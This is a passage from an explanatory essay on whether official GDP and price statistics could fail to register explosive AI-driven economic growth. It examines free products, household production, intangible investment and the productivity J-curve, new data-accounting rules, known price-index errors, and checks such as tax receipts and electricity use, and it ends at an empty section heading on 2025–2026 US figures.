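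The economists Charles Hulten and Leonard Nakamura call this output-saving technical change. Coyle and Poquiz expect AI to cause more of it, for example when a chatbot accurately tells patients whether they need to see a doctor. They think total output may eventually rise, but that people's welfare and measured output could move in opposite directions for a while.

Evidence on the size of this effect is thin, but some research examines how people use AI at home. Schubert (2026), in *The largest productivity impact of AI may be happening at home*, describes a study with Michael Blank and Miao Ben Zhang of how Americans browse the internet. The study used records from more than 200,000 households, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Household Use of AI Yields Bigger Productivity Gains Than Seen by Business*. Households might have adopted ChatGPT for many reasons, so the researchers compared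 them by how much they had visited websites in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, for tasks that it could later do. They estimate that adopting ChatGPT raised the share of online time households spent on leisure by 31 percentage points and cut the share spent on chores such as job searches, shopping and studying by 21 points.

The researchers infer from these changes that ChatGPT makes people 76% to 176% more efficient at online chores, which means a person could do the same chores in 36% to 57% of the time. They calculated this gain with a model of how people divide their time, without observing how many chores people finished, and Schubert acknowledges that the model's assumptions are debatable. The study also looks mostly at work people were already doing for themselves, and doing that work faster doesn't change GDP. It therefore doesn't show how many households stopped paying a tutor or a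 translator, which would lower GDP.

BEA counts unpaid work at home in a satellite account for household production, but Coyle (2024) observes in *Why Digital Technologies Make Life More Complicated* that both the American and the British figures appear only occasionally and get little attention. Coyle proposes a "GDP-H" that would count the unpaid economy.

The usual method of valuing household production multiplies the hours people spend on a chore by the wage of someone who does it for a living, so it could miss gains from AI. If the million households preparing their own tax returns each spent two hours on the work, then at $20 an hour they would add $40 million to household production, replacing $300 million of paid advice. If a better chatbot then cut the work to one hour, their measured output would halve, although they would still complete a million returns. Statisticians have the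 same problem with government offices whose output they measure by inputs. Coyle and Poquiz argue that household accounts will need to include machines and software as well as labour.

### How much would free AI have to hide?

Erdil and Besiroglu think free products are unlikely to conceal explosive growth. They conclude from earlier attempts to count free products that these contribute at most about a tenth of GDP growth, or a few tenths of a percentage point a year. They cite Nakamura and colleagues' result as 0.03 points, which is the effect on nominal growth. The correct figure, 0.08 points, is still tiny beside growth of 2.5%. If free products continued to account for a tenth of growth, measured growth would be 27% in an economy growing 30% a year.

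The record is a little less reassuring than they suggest. The 0.63 points for smartphone cameras would be about a third of measured growth over the years the Facebook study covers. If Americans had gained the $900 a month from digital products over 30 years, counting it would have added a little over half a point to annual growth. But these are the high estimates, and omissions of this size are far too small to hide growth of 30%.

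AI that replaces paid labour could distort measured growth more than past free products did, because it can displace much more spending. Encyclopedias, maps and camera film were never a large part of household budgets, while people spend heavily on schooling, health care and professional advice. If services that made up half of all spending moved into the home over ten years, measured growth would be about 4 percentage points a year too low if the displaced workers all found other jobs at the same pay. It would be 7 points too low if they all stayed idle, and measured GDP would halve over the decade.

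This calculation counts only what people used to buy, but free AI would also give millions of people tutors and advisers they could never afford. Most of them value those services at less than the old price, or they would have paid it. Likewise, on the chatbot's demand curve, the 20 people who joined once it was free added only $200 of value, compared with $4,800 for the original 80.

If the economy grew 30% a year for ten years while reported GDP grew 3% a year, the economy would grow 13.8-fold and GDP 1.3-fold. For free AI to explain the difference, the benefits missing from GDP would have to reach more than nine times GDP by the end, or about $390 trillion a year in the United States. The highest survey estimate today is $183 billion, so it would have to more than double every year. If it kept growing at last year's 58% instead, it would reach about $18 trillion after ten years, and growth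 including it would average under 7% a year, well above the reported 3% but far below 30%.

It is also unclear why so much would be free. A company whose AI can replace a $300 tax adviser has a good reason to charge for it. Once it does, the service is included in GDP, and the remaining error depends on whether statisticians adjust its price for quality. Forecasts of explosive growth also rely on machines that build more machines. Tax returns prepared by a chatbot could be free, but houses, power stations and robots use materials and energy that somebody has to pay for. GDP counts these goods when people or firms buy them, or when firms build them for their own use.

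## Gains that arrive slowly and investment that is not counted

AI could also transform the economy without growth ever reaching 30% a year, because the gains might take decades to arrive. In *Will AI Soon Lead to Double-Digit Growth?* (2026), the economists Benjamin Moll and Alex Imas suggest first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out what growth rate that implies.

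| Total rise in income | Growth a year if it takes 15 years | If it takes 30 years | If it takes 80 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 4.7% | 2.3% | 0.9% |
| 10-fold | 16.6% | 8.0% | 2.9% |
| 100-fold | 36% | 16.6% | 5.9% |
| 10,000-fold | 85% | 36% | 12% |

At 2% annual growth, a tenfold rise takes 116 years. Most people would call a tenfold rise in 30 years a transformation, but it requires average growth of only 8% a year.

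Growth is also unlikely to jump suddenly. If it stayed at 2% a year for the next five years, it would have to average 6.1% a year over the following ten for incomes to double within 15 years, or 25% a year for them to rise tenfold.

### Moll and Imas's case for single digits

Moll and Imas expect AI's abilities to keep improving extremely fast, and they accept that a standard growth model can produce explosive growth if machines replace workers. But they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They think 4–5% is a more reasonable baseline, though they don't call it a forecast.

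They argue that double-digit growth would require five things at once. AI has to automate work quickly across the whole economy. People have to keep spending heavily on what it automates, even though they may prefer human company or want things that depend on scarce materials. Buyers have to be able to afford the extra output, and firms have to invest to produce it. AI-enabled cyberattacks must not destroy too much value. Finally, AI has to automate research, so that technology improves explosively.

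The five conditions are related, since AI that can automate research can probably automate much else. If they were independent and each had a 60% chance, all five would hold only 8% of the time. Erdil and Besiroglu warn against multiplying the probabilities of such objections as if they were independent, because several depend on the same elasticity of substitution.

The fifth condition may not be necessary. In one of Erdil and Besiroglu's models, output grows more than 30% a year without any improvement in technology if an AI that can do one worker's job costs $15,000 to build and people invest a fifth of output. The $15,000 comes from a rough estimate of how much computing a human brain does. They say explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 computer prices if the true amount is at the high end of such estimates.

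Erdil and Besiroglu are also less worried about scarce materials. The solar energy reaching the Earth is about a thousand times the energy people use, and buildings and roads cover only about 1.5% of habitable land. They conclude that output could grow at least 100-fold before reaching these limits, which would allow explosive growth if the transition took 20 years or less. A 100-fold rise over 20 years averages 26% a year, so growth would pass 30% only if it was faster in some years than in others.

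If Moll and Imas are right, BEA will report growth of 4 or 5% because output is actually growing at that rate. They mention that GDP may miss some of AI's benefits, but they mainly argue that growth will be slow, which accurate statistics would show.

Moll staked $40,000 in the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, but the bet tests the essay's claim only loosely, because Moll would win if growth reached 12% in 2032 or 30% in 2036, even though either would contradict the essay.

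### How far apart the forecasts are

Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a collection of growth forecasts that the economist Tom Cunningham divided into those of AI insiders and those of economists and institutions. Moll and Imas note that double-digit forecasts, like Dario Amodei's and Sholto Douglas's, are common among the insiders. Many of the economists quoted in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* doubted that a developed country could sustain even 10% growth, because none has done so before.

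Economists also disagree among themselves, as MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* shows with a formula that several of them use:

The gain in total factor productivity (TFP) from AI equals the share of GDP in tasks AI can affect, multiplied by the share of those tasks worth automating, the cost saving, and labour's share of income.

Daron Acemoglu's figures are 20%, 23%, 27% and 53.5%, which multiply to a gain of 0.66% over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel use 60%, 50%, 40% and 57%, and get 6.8%. None of their figures is more than three times Acemoglu's, but their result is about ten times as large.

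Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and three co-authors use a similar formula in an economic model for Anthropic. Their extreme scenario gives a gain of 13.4% over six years, or about 2.1 percentage points a year. Moll and Imas point out that GDP growth in this model reaches double digits only in that scenario. The formula adds up savings on existing tasks, so it leaves out the feedback that drives explosive growth.

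### Growth that comes at the end

Erdil and Besiroglu consider the objection that automation will be slow. A 10,000-fold gain would not be explosive if it came evenly over 80 years, but they think automation would take 30 or 40 years at most. They also doubt that the gains would come evenly, because automating the last tasks removes the last bottlenecks.

Suppose machines take over 1% of all tasks each year and supply 100 times as much of each task as people did. Assume also that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and that displaced workers stay idle. Output as a multiple of its starting level is then 1/(1 − 0.99a), where a is the fraction of tasks that machines do.

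| Year | Tasks automated | Output (start = 1) | Growth that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 2.0 | 2% |
| 80 | 80% | 4.8 | 5% |
| 90 | 90% | 9.2 | 9% |
| 95 | 95% | 17 | 17% |
| 98 | 98% | 34 | 33% |
| 100 | 100% | 100 | 99% |

Growth averages 2.5% a year for 90 years, and then output rises almost 11-fold in the final decade. Decades of ordinary growth would therefore not rule out an explosion.

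The burst at the end happens only if machines keep taking over the same number of tasks each year until none are left. In Jones and Tonetti's estimates of past automation, machines took over fewer tasks each year as fewer remained, which kept growth fairly steady. If that pattern continued, the share of tasks left to people would take about 40 years to halve again.

In the example, growth peaks at 17% if machines never get beyond 95% of tasks. Growth can still go much higher under that limit if machines reach it quickly. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* shows this by limiting how many tasks AI could ever do in Tom Davidson's model of AI development and leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

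| Most tasks AI can ever do | When growth exceeds 10% a year | Peak growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | From 2037 on | 85% |
| 95% | 2037 to 2084 | 71% |
| 80% | 2038 to 2052 | 44% |
| 60% | 2038 to 2048 | 23% |
| 40% | 2044 to 2049 | 12% |
| 20% | Never | 6% |

Moll and Imas limit their claim to the next 10 to 15 years, while Erdil and Besiroglu consider the whole century. Both claims could be right if automation starts slowly and eventually reaches nearly every task.

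### The productivity J-curve

A delay can also make the statistics wrong for a while. To get much out of AI, a firm may have to retrain its staff, clean up its records and redesign its work. The firm pays employees for this work, but the work produces nothing it can sell that year. It does create intangible capital, which means lasting productive assets without physical form.

If a firm buys an oven, statisticians count it as investment, which is part of GDP. If it spends the same amount teaching staff to work with AI, they treat the cost as an ordinary expense. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) models how this distorts measured total factor productivity. While firms are building up intangible capital, such as these skills, statisticians miss part of their output and understate productivity growth. Later, this uncounted capital raises output, so they overstate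 productivity growth. Plotted over time, the error dips and then rises, like a J.

The correction adds the missing investment to output and the missing capital to inputs. If hours and ordinary capital don't change, the result is approximately

measured TFP growth = true TFP growth + (s_U × g_U) − (s_N × g_N).

Here s_U is the value of intangible capital's annual contribution as a share of measured output, and g_U is the growth of that capital. Likewise, s_N is new intangible investment as a share of measured output, and g_N is the growth of that investment. If ordinary capital is also growing, g_U and g_N are growth in excess of ordinary capital's growth.

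Suppose an economy produces 100 units of output a year with a fixed workforce and fixed equipment. Firms spend four years reorganising around AI. Each unit they spend on this adds 0.25 units to output in every later year.

| Year | Spent on reorganising | Intangible capital at the start | Total output | Measured output | Measured TFP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | – |
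| 1 | 4 | 0 | 100 | 96 | −4.0% |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 101 | 93 | −3.1% |
| 3 | 8 | 12 | 103 | 95 | +2.2% |
| 4 | 4 | 20 | 105 | 101 | +6.3% |
| 5 | 0 | 24 | 106 | 106 | +5.0% |
| 6 | 0 | 24 | 106 | 106 | 0% |

True TFP growth is zero throughout because all the extra output comes from capital that firms paid for. But a statistician would see two bad years and then a productivity boom. In year 4, the formula gives 3.2% × 67% + 8.4% × 50% = 6.3%. The second term is positive because investment fell by half, which freed workers to make things that statisticians count.

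Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson used stock prices to estimate the effect in real data. If investors add more than a dollar to a company's value for each dollar it spends on computers, the excess may reflect the training and reorganisation that went with them. The researchers found a substantial J-curve for software and a smaller one for computer hardware. After correcting for both, they put the level of American TFP 11.3% above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above at the end of 2017.

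The gap widened between those dates, but this adds only about 0.3 percentage points a year to TFP growth. The estimate may also be too high, because investors might value companies with many computers for other reasons, such as weak competition. Stock prices would be an even less reliable guide to AI if investors were too optimistic about it.

The J-curve mostly affects firms that use AI. Statisticians immediately count an AI company's spending on chips and data centres as investment. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that some economists expected a delay while businesses shifted money from labour to computing. That shift could leave GDP unchanged at first even if statisticians counted everything, because one kind of spending would replace another.

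### Electricity and computers

The economist Robert Solow wrote in 1987, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." This became known as the Solow paradox. American labour productivity grew about 1.5% a year between 1973 and 1995, roughly half its earlier postwar rate, although firms were buying many computers. It grew nearly 3% a year from then until about 2004, and then slowed again.

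The economic historian Paul David compared computers with electricity in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison's first power stations opened in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove machines in American factories. Their share did not pass half until around 1920, and manufacturing productivity then grew rapidly for a decade.

At first, many factory owners replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to each machine. The larger gains came when they gave every machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work and put up lighter, single-storey buildings.

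Most of the delay in productivity gains from electricity was real, although these delays are often cited as evidence that GDP could miss an AI boom. Factories with the old belts were not producing much more than the statistics recorded. The J-curve applies only to the part of their output that went into developing new methods and training people to use them. Likewise, computers were still a small part of firms' equipment when Solow made his remark, so even large benefits from each computer would have added little to national productivity.

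The growth that followed was also modest compared with the AI forecasts. Productivity growth rose by about 1.5 percentage points after 1995, and the increase lasted less than ten years.

Coyle and Poquiz argue that economic statistics show a transformation only after long delays. They imagine statisticians tracing the flow of goods between industries during the Industrial Revolution. The statisticians' figures would have shown more steam engines and more cotton, but not the change from home workshops to factories. Seeing that change would have required counting factories and their workers. The growth in cotton output would still have shown up in GDP.

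### What the new accounting rules change

Statisticians have been adding intangible assets to GDP for decades. BEA began counting software as investment in the late 1990s and research and development in 2013. The next addition is data. The 2025 edition of the System of National Accounts (SNA), the international rulebook for measuring GDP, classifies data as a produced asset. The UN Statistics Division's *Data Handbook* says the UN Statistical Commission endorsed this in 2024. The target for countries to adopt the new rules is 2029–2030.

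Under the 2008 edition, statisticians counted a database as an asset but not the information in it, as Singh (2025) explains. They did count data a firm bought from another company. The new rules also cover data that firms produce for themselves and use for more than a year.

The change for AI is smaller. The new edition makes AI a separate subcategory of computer software. Strassner says in *AI Data and the Update of the System of National Accounts* that this would let countries separate AI from other programs when that is useful. Software already counts as investment, so the new subcategory doesn't raise GDP.

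Firms don't sell most of the data they produce for themselves, so the new rules value it at what it costs to make. *Toward Economics Statistics On* (Santiago Calderón, 2026) describes how BEA plans to do this. For each occupation, BEA multiplies employment by average pay and by the share of work that goes into producing lasting data, then scales up the result to cover equipment and other costs. It estimates the shares partly from the skills that employers ask for in job advertisements. The shares range from 10% for software developers to 90% for data entry clerks, with database administrators at 60%.

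American businesses and government invested an estimated $875 billion in data in 2024, about 3% of GDP. But counting this investment raises average annual GDP growth between 2002 and 2024 only from 2.14% to 2.21%. Data investment was already large at the start of the period, so including it raises the level of GDP much more than its growth rate.

Samuels, Santiago Calderón and Garner (2026), in *The Impact of Capitalizing Data on Productivity Growth in the U.S*, found that counting data has an even smaller effect on productivity, lowering measured TFP growth by about 0.02 percentage points a year. Data becomes an input as well as an output, so some growth previously attributed to TFP is attributed to capital instead. The J-curve formula helps explain why the effect is so small. Investment in data has grown about 4.5% a year and the stock of data about 4.6%, so the errors from leaving data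 out of both output and inputs nearly cancel.

They may not cancel during an AI boom, and valuing data at cost could then cause other problems. Suppose ten employees compile a database at a cost of $1 million, and the next year AI produces an equally good one for $50,000. Nominal investment falls 95%, and measured real investment stays the same only if statisticians also record a 95% fall in the price of data. BEA's proposed price index adjusts for productivity using a five-year average of TFP growth in the data processing and computer programming industries, so it would respond slowly to a sudden drop in cost.

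Coyle and Poquiz raise the same concern about valuing data at cost, since generative AI already makes it much cheaper to use unorganised information. They also point out that firms can make advertising images, jingles and perhaps eventually whole films with AI for almost nothing. If a firm uses such work for years, statisticians should count it as investment, but its cost is a poor measure of its value.

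The new rules also leave out most of what concerns Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson. Singh lists only a few changes that affect GDP or related totals, such as those for data, central banks and natural resources. When a firm pays its own staff to learn new methods or redesign their work, statisticians will still treat the cost as an ordinary expense.

### Could a J-curve hide growth of 30%?

For reported GDP to grow 3% a year while total output grew 30%, firms would have to put everything in between into uncounted investment.

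| Year | Total output | Reported GDP | Share of total output in uncounted investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| 1 | 130 | 103 | 21% |
| 2 | 169 | 106 | 37% |
| 3 | 220 | 109 | 50% |
| 5 | 371 | 116 | 69% |
| 10 | 1,379 | 134 | 90% |

By the third year, half of everything the economy produced would be training, reorganisation and other uncounted assets. If workers still received 60% of total income, their pay would exceed reported GDP, and firms as a whole would report a loss. It is hard to imagine this going unnoticed, or investors funding it for long.

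A more plausible boom would leave much less out of GDP. Suppose firms permanently raised uncounted investment from zero to 20% of total output. After that, reported GDP would be 20% too low, but it would grow as fast as total output. In an economy growing 2% a year, reported GDP would be about 11 years behind total output, which could easily change how people judged a new technology. At 30% growth, it would be only ten months behind.

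The J-curve could therefore hide the first year or two of explosive growth, but not a decade of it. It could also make growth look explosive when it wasn't. If uncounted investment fell from 20% of total output to 10% within a year, reported GDP would rise 12.5% even if total output didn't change. If total output also grew by an ordinary 2.5% and the population stayed constant, reported growth would be 15.3%, and MacAskill's side would win the bet.

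## How much growth could statistical error hide?

Besides leaving things out on purpose, statisticians can get prices wrong. Economists have spent decades estimating how large these price errors are, and those estimates can be compared with the error that would hide explosive growth.

### The error required

If real output grows 30% in a year and agencies report 3%, their deflator must overstate prices by 26% (1.30 ÷ 1.03 = 1.26). If total spending rises 5%, for example, they would report 1.9% inflation when prices had actually fallen 19%. To keep reporting 3% while output keeps growing 30%, they would have to add an error of the same size every year, and after ten years they would overstate the price level about tenfold.

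People would notice if the same loaf of bread got 19% cheaper every year, and so would BLS, whose matched-model method works well for products that don't change. The error would therefore have to come from new or changing products. The table shows how fast the prices of those products would have to fall if the agencies recorded 1.9% inflation for them and measured everything else correctly.

| Share of spending on mismeasured products | True price change a year |
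|---|---|
| 100% | −19% |
| 50% | −36% |
| 25% | −60% |
| 10% | −90% |

The last row is more plausible than it looks, since Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the price of running AI models falls 94% a year. If a tenth of all final spending went to AI, and statisticians recorded no fall in its price, the error would be large enough. But total AI spending was only 0.7% of American GDP in 2025, and much of that went to intermediate goods. Buyers would also have to keep spending a tenth of their money on AI as its price fell 90% every year, which requires an elasticity of substitution of about 1.

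### Known errors in price indices

The best-known estimate of error in American price statistics comes from the Boskin Commission's *Toward a More Accurate Measure of the Cost of Living* (1996). The commission, five economists appointed by the Senate Finance Committee, reviewed research on each source of error in the consumer price index and added up the errors. They concluded that the index overstated the rise in the cost of living by 1.1 percentage points a year, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.6. New products and missed improvements in quality accounted for at least half a point.

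The error in real GDP was probably smaller, because some of the 1.1 points came from shoppers switching to goods that had become relatively cheaper, and chain-weighting already accounts for that switching in GDP.

Critics doubted that the commission had the direction of the quality error right. BLS was already adjusting for quality, and Brent Moulton and Karin Moses calculated that these adjustments lowered measured inflation by 1.8 percentage points in 1995. According to The New York Review of Books, some economists believed that BLS might be overestimating quality improvements by at least as much as the commission thought it was underestimating them.

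When a competitor's better product drives an old one off the market, BLS often fills the gap in its index with the average price change of the surviving products. *Missing Growth from Creative Destruction* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the resulting error with an example in which 80% of products don't improve and rise 4% in price. Existing makers improve another 10%, and new producers replace the last 10% with better versions. Quality-adjusted prices fall 6% in both of these groups. True inflation is 2%, but a statistician who ignores the replaced products gets 2.9%. If spending grows 4%, measured real growth is 1.1% instead of 2%.

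Nobody has price data on every replaced product, so Aghion and colleagues infer the error from market shares. If surviving products lose customers to new ones, the new ones are presumably better or cheaper. In their model,

missing growth = ln(S₀ / S₁) / (ε − 1),

where S₀ and S₁ are the surviving products' shares of spending in the first and second year. The elasticity ε is above 1 here because it describes competing products, such as two restaurants, which replace each other fairly easily. If the share falls from 98% to 97% and ε is 3, statisticians have missed about 0.5% of growth.

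The researchers used employment at American workplaces outside farming as a stand-in for spending. They found that statisticians had missed 0.54 percentage points of growth a year between 1983 and 2013, or 22% of true productivity growth. Hotels, restaurants and shops accounted for over 60% of the missing growth, and manufacturing accounted for very little.

This method makes the strong assumptions that every new workplace is a source of new products and that workplaces more than five years old never introduce any. A chain that opens a restaurant in a growing suburb gains market share even if its food is no better than anyone else's. The estimate drops to 0.23 points if the researchers count new workplaces as soon as they open, instead of waiting five years for them to grow, and to 0.15 points if they track firms instead of workplaces. A different method, which infers the rate of innovation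 from how firms grow and shrink, gives 0.99 points.

Even adding the top of the Boskin range to the highest of these estimates gives an error of only 2.6 points, so agencies would report growth of more than 27% in an economy growing 30%. But errors of this kind could increase with the pace of change, because faster innovation makes more products disappear. If statisticians again missed 22% of growth, they would report 23%. The largest share missed in the study is 43%, for 1983 to 1993 under the alternative method. If they missed that share, they would report 17%, which is well below the threshold for explosive growth but still far above any growth the United States has experienced in peacetime. They would have to miss 90% of the growth to report 3%.

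### The slowdown after 2004

American productivity growth slowed sharply after 2004, as smartphones and social networks were spreading. Several economists suspected that the statistics were missing some of the growth. Two studies from 2016 tested this and found that mismeasurement could explain little of the slowdown.

Syverson (2016), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, first estimated how much output would have to be missing from the statistics for mismeasurement to explain the slowdown. US labour productivity grew 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004, then 1.3% a year until 2015. Without the slowdown, GDP in 2015 would have been about $2.7 trillion (15%) higher.

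Chad Syverson then looked for signs of that output by comparing countries. If statisticians were missing the benefits of digital technology, productivity growth should have slowed more in countries that used or produced more of it. Growth slowed in 29 of 30 countries, but the size of the slowdown had no clear relationship with the share of households with broadband or the share of the economy made up of digital industries. With only about 25 countries in each comparison, Syverson could not rule out a modest relationship. By the usual statistical standard, the broadband result is compatible with an extra slowdown of about 0.3 percentage points a year in a country where the share of households with broadband was 20 percentage points higher, compared with an average slowdown of 1.2 points.

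Syverson also calculated how wrong the price indices would have to be. The industries that make computers, software and other digital products accounted for 7.7% of GDP in 2004. To produce all the missing output, their productivity would have had to rise 363% in 11 years, or about 15% a year. Their prices would have had to fall 9.3% a year, instead of the 1.4% in the official data. Even the most generous estimate of what people gained from internet access was less than a third of the missing $2.7 trillion.

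The main limitation of Syverson's analysis is that he looked for the error in digital products, while Aghion and colleagues found most of it in restaurants and shops. But their estimate of the error rose by only 0.17 percentage points between 1996–2005 and 2006–2013, while measured growth fell by 1.7 points, so error across the whole economy still doesn't explain most of the slowdown.

Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016), in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, corrected the data directly. They replaced official price indices for computers and communications equipment with indices based on detailed research, and made rougher corrections for specialised equipment and software. They also added investment in training, branding and other intangible capital that GDP leaves out.

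| Labour productivity growth a year | 1978–95 | 1995–2004 | 2004–14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published figures | 1.50% | 3.26% | 1.44% |
| With new prices for computers and communications equipment | 1.62% | 3.53% | 1.57% |
| With new prices for specialised equipment and software too | 1.71% | 3.64% | 1.63% |
| With uncounted intangible investment too | 1.80% | 3.75% | 1.62% |

The corrections raise growth in every period, but they raise it most before 2004. The slowdown therefore gets worse, from 1.8 points to 2.1.

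Some of the errors the researchers found were large. Between 2004 and 2014, official computer prices fell 6.6% a year, while the researchers' index fell 18.6%. After 2010, the official index for personal computers barely differed from the average price of a machine, which implied that computers had stopped improving. But by then the United States imported most of its computers, and GDP counts only domestic production. Computers and communications equipment fell from 2.9% of business output in the late 1990s to 0.5% in 2014. An error of 12 percentage points a year on 0.5% of output lowers measured growth by 0.06 points.

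Some errors made growth look too fast. When American firms switched to cheaper foreign suppliers, statisticians missed the saving and underestimated the volume of imports. Byrne and colleagues think this overstated growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year between 1995 and 2004.

Martin Baily accepted the study's conclusion in a comment published with it, but warned that readers might wrongly infer that statisticians measure productivity well overall. Statisticians make no serious attempt to measure improvements in hospital care, for example. The official data showed no productivity growth in services or construction between 1987 and 2013, which Baily took as a sign of possible measurement problems.

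Both studies test whether the error grew after 2004, so a constant error of two points a year would not have affected their results. The claim about AI, however, requires the error to grow from a point or two today to 27 points, and it hardly grew during the digital boom of the 2000s.

### What revisions can show

Erdil and Besiroglu instead look at revisions to GDP estimates. BEA publishes a first estimate within weeks of a quarter's end, then revises it as fuller data come in. If the agency tended to miss accelerations, its revisions should be systematically upward when growth was strong.

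Erdil and Besiroglu cite several studies that found no such pattern, including a 1986 paper by Gregory Mankiw and Matthew Shapiro on American data and a 1997 comparison of the G7 countries. Dennis Fixler and two co-authors examined six comprehensive revisions between 1985 and 2009, in which BEA reworked its estimates using more complete sources. They found little correlation between the size of the revisions and the first estimates. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that American statisticians are unlikely to have systematically underestimated past accelerations.

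That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Revisions show how well early estimates predict later ones, which depends mostly on how well BEA guesses sales and incomes before it has the data. If the early and late estimates both use a computer price index that falls too slowly, they can agree and both be wrong. Both also leave out anything that GDP excludes by definition, so comparing them can't reveal what is missing. Comprehensive revisions sometimes change definitions, as when BEA began counting software as investment, but they correct only the problems that BEA has already decided to fix.

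None of these studies covers a period when growth was close to 30%. But they do show that BEA doesn't routinely overlook a spending boom for long, which rules out one way the statistics could miss explosive growth.

### Would the agencies keep up?

Erdil and Besiroglu name three ways agencies could underestimate growth. They could be slow to include new products, collect data too rarely to catch a short burst of growth, or make random errors, for example when adjusting for quality.

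Delay in adding new products is the most serious of these problems. Byrne and colleagues note that video recorders and mobile phones entered the consumer price index about ten years after they appeared, when their prices had fallen by around 80%, or 15% a year. If such products took 2% of spending during those years, leaving them out would have lowered measured growth by about 0.3 points a year. Even if people spent all their money on products like these, the error would be about 20% a year, less than the 26% required.

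Infrequent data collection would mostly delay the detection of rapid growth. At 30% a year, output grows 6.8% in a single quarter, compared with 0.7% at 3% a year, so quarterly figures would show all but the briefest burst. Even if BEA's regular surveys missed all of the extra output, the next US economic census, held every five years, would show about three times as much output as expected, assuming stable prices.

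Random errors don't lower reported growth on average, because they are as likely to be positive as negative. Erdil and Besiroglu partly recognise this. They say that error should make someone confident of explosive growth a little less sure that agencies will report it, and someone confident of slow growth a little less sure that they won't. Suppose the typical error (one standard deviation) were 5 points, far larger than anything in the record. If true growth were 35%, agencies would have a 16% chance of reporting less than 30%, and if it were 25%, they would have the same chance of reporting more than 30%. An error of 27 points would be practically impossible, and over ten years independent errors would largely cancel out.

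Their main reply is that statistical agencies would adapt. They expect governments to want accurate figures in a fast-changing economy, agency budgets to grow roughly in line with output, and statisticians to get better tools. They doubt that outsiders can predict a large error that competent agencies will fail to correct, though they admit their knowledge of how the agencies work is limited.

The agencies' record partly supports this reply. After the Boskin report, BLS changed how it calculates the consumer price index seven times in two and a half years, according to GAO's *Consumer Price Index*, an audit for Congress. But an economy growing 30% a year would almost double in that time. Agencies have also left some predictable errors in place for decades. BEA began adjusting computer prices for quality in the 1980s, yet the gap between its index and the one Byrne and colleagues prefer was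 wider after 2004 than before.

Statistical agencies have recently struggled to maintain their existing surveys. In 2025, BLS stopped collecting prices in Buffalo, Lincoln and Provo because it could no longer afford to, and a government shutdown prevented it from publishing a consumer price index for October. By then, only about two-thirds of households were answering the monthly survey used to calculate the unemployment rate, down from about nine in ten in the early 2010s. Smaller samples mainly add random error, but an agency that struggles to maintain its existing surveys will find it harder to start new ones for AI products. Erdil and Besiroglu's argument doesn't cover a decline in the agencies' quality, because they define output in a way that excludes it.

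They judge it "unlikely" that measurement errors would be large and systematic enough to keep explosive growth out of the statistics. That seems right, but the size of the error required is a better reason to believe it than their confidence in the agencies. Statisticians make predictable errors and can take decades to fix them, but those errors have usually lowered measured growth by a percentage point or two a year, or less.

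### Checks that don't depend on the deflator

An error of 26% a year would also leave traces outside the price indices, though which ones depends on how it arose.

Income missing from GDP statistics would still show up in tax receipts and profits. Suppose a government takes 30% of national income in tax. If incomes rose 30% in a year but statisticians recorded a rise of only 5%, tax receipts would appear to jump from 30% of GDP to 37%, and the finance ministry would notice within months.

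BEA has a similar check. It adds up wages, profits and other incomes from different data than it uses for GDP, and the two totals should match. Syverson found that income had exceeded GDP by an average of 0.4% of GDP a year since 2004. Firms paying people to make things they gave away could produce such a gap, but that explanation doesn't fit well with the evidence, because the gap opened in 1998, during the productivity boom, and wages were falling as a share of income while profits were rising.

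None of these checks can detect a wrong deflator. In the example where spending rises 5% and prices actually fall 19%, wages, profits and tax receipts can all rise 5%, in line with recorded spending. The accounts would then balance even though measured real growth was wrong by 27 points.

Physical quantities, such as kilowatt-hours of electricity or tonnes of freight, are a better check on the deflator because they don't need adjusting for inflation. Erdil and Besiroglu mention that energy use and chip production could grow explosively even if GDP did not. If output grew 30% a year for ten years while the electricity needed for each unit of output fell 5% a year, electricity use would still rise about eightfold. If the growth came from machines building more machines, lorries and trains would also have to carry far more steel, concrete and parts. Electricity use outside data centres is more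 informative than the total, because data centres can use much more electricity without the rest of the economy growing quickly.

Electricity and freight data would be much less useful for detecting better services, such as the improvements in hospital care that Baily thinks statisticians already miss. Americans spend roughly 18% of GDP on health care, so if all the hidden growth were there, care would have to become about 3.6 times as good every year, which would presumably show up in death rates.

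## What US statistics show of AI in 2025 and 2026

AI has become very capable, while the American economy is growing at a fairly ordinary rate. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a note by Federal Reserve staff, reports that the length of the software tasks AI can complete has been doubling every several months. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a longer Federal Reserve staff paper, cites the apparent resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, as an example of AI speeding up research.

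### The latest growth and productivity figures

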